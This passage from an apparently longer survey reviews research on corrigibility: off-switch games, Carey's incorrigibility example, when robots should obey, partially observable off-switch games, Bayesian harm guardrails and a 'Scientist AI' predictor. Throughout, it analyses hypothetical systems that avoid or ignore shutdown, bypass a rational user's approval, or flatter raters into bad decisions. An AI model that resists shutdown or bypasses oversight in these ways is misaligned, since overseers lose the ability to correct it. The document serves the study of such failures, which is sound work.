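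A wrong model can easily produce this much confidence. In the earlier example with two false candidates, 30 wins and 20 losses made one of them about a million times as likely as the other. If a plan is good under that candidate and bad under the other, the system defers to people only if it estimates that they err in fewer than about one in a million decisions.

A system is sometimes right to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car knows better than the toddler what to do. They warn that an overconfident system will be hard to correct, but making it artificially unsure also makes it less useful. In their simulations, the system was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. They left the effects of a wrong model to future work.

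### An error the system has no doubts about

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, takes up that question. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The value of the risky action depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the human knows θ. In 10% of cases, a programming mistake flips a sign in the system's reward function:

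| θ | Safe action | Risky action, true value | Risky action, according to the faulty system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | −50 | 54 |

The faulty system is unsure about θ, but it prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so no order can change its choice. An off switch doesn't help, because the system expects to gain by continuing and assumes that people occasionally give random orders. In 5% of cases, θ is 1 and the system is faulty, which leads to a loss of 50. This reduces the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so people would be better off without the system.

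Hard-coding the system to obey shutdown orders fixes this example. The human can order the safe action and press the switch if the system disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But the faulty system avoids the situation in which the switch works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. A reward equal to what it would have received by continuing works if avoiding the switch makes the system slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it makes the system slightly better off.

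Carey concludes that the off-switch theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". Carey instead proposes a small shutdown module with verified code, which overrides the rest of the system even if the system's prior or reward function is wrong. The system should also have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not construct one.

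*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead writes values such as honesty and low impact into the objective. It bounds the probability of failure in terms of the error in the learned utility. Suppose that error is at most ε for every possible history, and that the agent's policy comes within η of the best learned utility. If replacing a lie with a true statement always raises true utility by at least Δ, the agent lies with probability at most (2ε + η)/Δ. With ε and η both 0.01 and Δ = 1, that is 3%. The bound's weak point is ε, because it must cover the largest error on any possible history, and training a reward model does not control that error.

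### When should a system obey?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a system that receives an order in each round, infers the human's reward function from all the orders so far, and decides whether to obey. If its model is right, the best such system does at least as well as one that always obeys, and strictly better if the human makes mistakes. It also becomes less obedient as it learns, and in the long run it follows an order only if the order is optimal.

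The effect of a wrong model depends on which part is wrong. As in the earlier results, assuming the wrong choice sharpness doesn't change what a maximum-likelihood system does, but it can change what a Bayesian system does. Suppose a Bayesian system starts with odds of nine to one that action A is better than B by 1 rather than worse by 1, and the human then orders B. If the system assumes a sharpness of 1, the odds fall to 3.3 to one and it disobeys. If it assumes 3, they fall below one to one and it obeys. Underestimating people's reliability therefore makes a Bayesian system less obedient.

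Leaving out features that people care about is more harmful than adding irrelevant ones. In simulations with ten actions per round, systems with missing features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a system that always obeyed. Systems with irrelevant extra features were more obedient and still outperformed one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards too many features.

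They also propose a test of whether the system has the right features. A maximum-likelihood system that does should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, since some reward function usually makes that order optimal. The system obeys every order for an initial period and checks how often a reward function fitted to a single order would recommend that order. If the rate is too low, it obeys permanently. With a ten-round initial period, the test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen results after that period when none were.

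Carey points out that the test can miss an error in how the system represents actions. Suppose the system confuses a good action with a bad one and always performs the bad one. It sees the human choose what it takes to be the same action every time, predicts this perfectly and passes the test. If the good action is shutting down, the system will ignore shutdown orders from then on.

Even a perfectly rational human may not be able to correct a wrong prior by acting normally. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an assistant can remain unsure of a person's goal if the action it sees is optimal for two goals, and links this to incorrigibility. Suppose the action is the only optimal one for the true goal and one of three optimal actions for a false goal. If the person is equally likely to pick any optimal action, seeing this one triples the odds of the true goal. An assistant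 that starts at nine to one against the true goal is then still at three to one against it. If the action is the only optimal one for both goals, the odds don't change, however often the person repeats it.

### When people and systems see different things

The off-switch theorem also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the system knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep the human rational and the goals shared. In their main example, a system has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the system knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

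| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the system always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only on version 2, which averages 1. The pair averages 1.75 if the system runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code. No policy does better, so an optimal system bypasses a rational user half the time.

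If the user knows everything the system knows, the system can always defer without losing anything. But closing only part of the gap between them can make the system defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, giving the user more information makes the best system defer less often. Giving the system less information, or letting it send more messages, can have the same effect. Full communication solves the problem. If the system in the main example could tell the user which code it has, always deferring would be worth 2.

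This problem differs from Carey's because nobody's model is wrong. Garber and colleagues assume that both sides know the rules of the game and that asking carries no penalty. They note that earlier work relaxed other assumptions; *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), for example, relaxed the noise model for human mistakes.

### Bounding harm with a posterior

A separate guardrail could block dangerous actions whether or not the system would defer. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee in which each member holds a different theory of the world and one of the theories is true. A majority vote can miss a danger that only the member with the true theory sees. If the committee instead uses its members' highest estimate of harm, it cannot underestimate the risk.

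The guardrail applies this rule to theories that remain plausible given the data. It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. If

α < δ · (prior probability of the true theory)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories kept. This holds for every action at every time, even if the data are not independent. The proof is short:

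1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.
2. It therefore stays above α.
3. The total in the rule is at most 1, so the guardrail always keeps the true theory.

The first step is the property of correct Bayesian updating that also protects a posterior sampler whose prior gives the truth a small but positive probability.

The prior on the true theory determines how cautious the guardrail has to be. If that prior is 1 in 1,000 and δ is 5%, α must be below 1 in 20,000, so a theory with very little support can block an action. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* suggests the simplicity prior described earlier, under which a true theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe would start with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. The guarantee can start later, with the posterior at that point replacing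 the prior, and data will usually have raised the true theory's probability by then. But developers cannot check that α is small enough, because they don't know which theory is true.

If the true theory has zero prior probability (the "grain of truth" condition fails), no α is small enough. The posterior then usually settles on the best-fitting wrong theories, which may be wrong about harm. For example, if every theory equates raters' approval with their interests, even the most cautious one will predict no harm from an answer that flatters someone into a bad decision.

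A related problem arises even if the class of theories includes the true one. One theory may define harm as what happens, and another as what gets recorded. They predict the same data while the records are accurate, so the data cannot distinguish them. If the records fail, the wrong theory fits the data better. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the first failure, so it could block attempts to tamper with the records.

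Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold. There were 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at the start, so the true rule always had a positive prior. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, deaths were frequent. For actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, large values of α usually led to underestimates of that chance. The experiment shows how much reward an agent can lose to the guardrail's caution when the model is right, but it does not test a wrong model.

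### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) builds on the guardrail to propose a "Scientist AI", which predicts the consequences of actions without pursuing goals of its own. It would reject an action if the estimated probability of harm exceeded a threshold. It could also reject questions whose premises seem almost impossible, because its estimates for them are unreliable.

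Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, then give a formal argument that such a predictor is unlikely to develop hidden goals. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those with about the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both should be small but does not measure them for a real system.

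This theorem does not protect against a wrong model, because it uses the Bayesian posterior to define "dangerous". If the posterior wrongly classes an action as safe, a predictor that copies the posterior counts as safe too. The paper says that the posterior can be mistaken because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior, and that whether it recognises the relevant hazards is "not settled by our theorems".

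The 2026 guardrail also uses the posterior's average estimate of harm instead of the estimate from the most alarming plausible theory. A theory that predicts certain disaster and has 1% of the posterior raises the average to at least 1%, which may be enough to block the action, but the same theory with a millionth of the posterior probably wouldn't block it.

Recording a rater's choice as something the rater did avoids the crude mistake of treating it as a fact about which answer is better. But the predictor still has to infer what the rater wants from that choice, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to that inference.

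### RLHF does not keep this uncertainty

Standard RLHF has neither kind of protection. It optimises a single fitted reward function and keeps no posterior over what people want, so nothing in the method makes the trained policy treat a correction as evidence that the reward function was wrong. A chatbot trained this way may still ask questions or accept being stopped, but only if training happened to favour that behaviour.

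Adding a posterior to the second stage would not be enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if the average reward were certain. In RLHF, a response worth +3 or −1 with equal probability has the same effect on training as one worth exactly 1. Uncertainty matters only if the system can act on it, for instance by asking which value is right before it responds. The pessimistic methods described earlier use uncertainty to avoid poorly tested responses, not to decide when to consult a person.

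Garber and colleagues cite an argument that assistance games, the family of models that includes the off-switch game, are better than RLHF because the same policy both learns the reward and acts, so it can choose to ask. In RLHF, developers decide when to collect more comparisons and have to make any corrections themselves.
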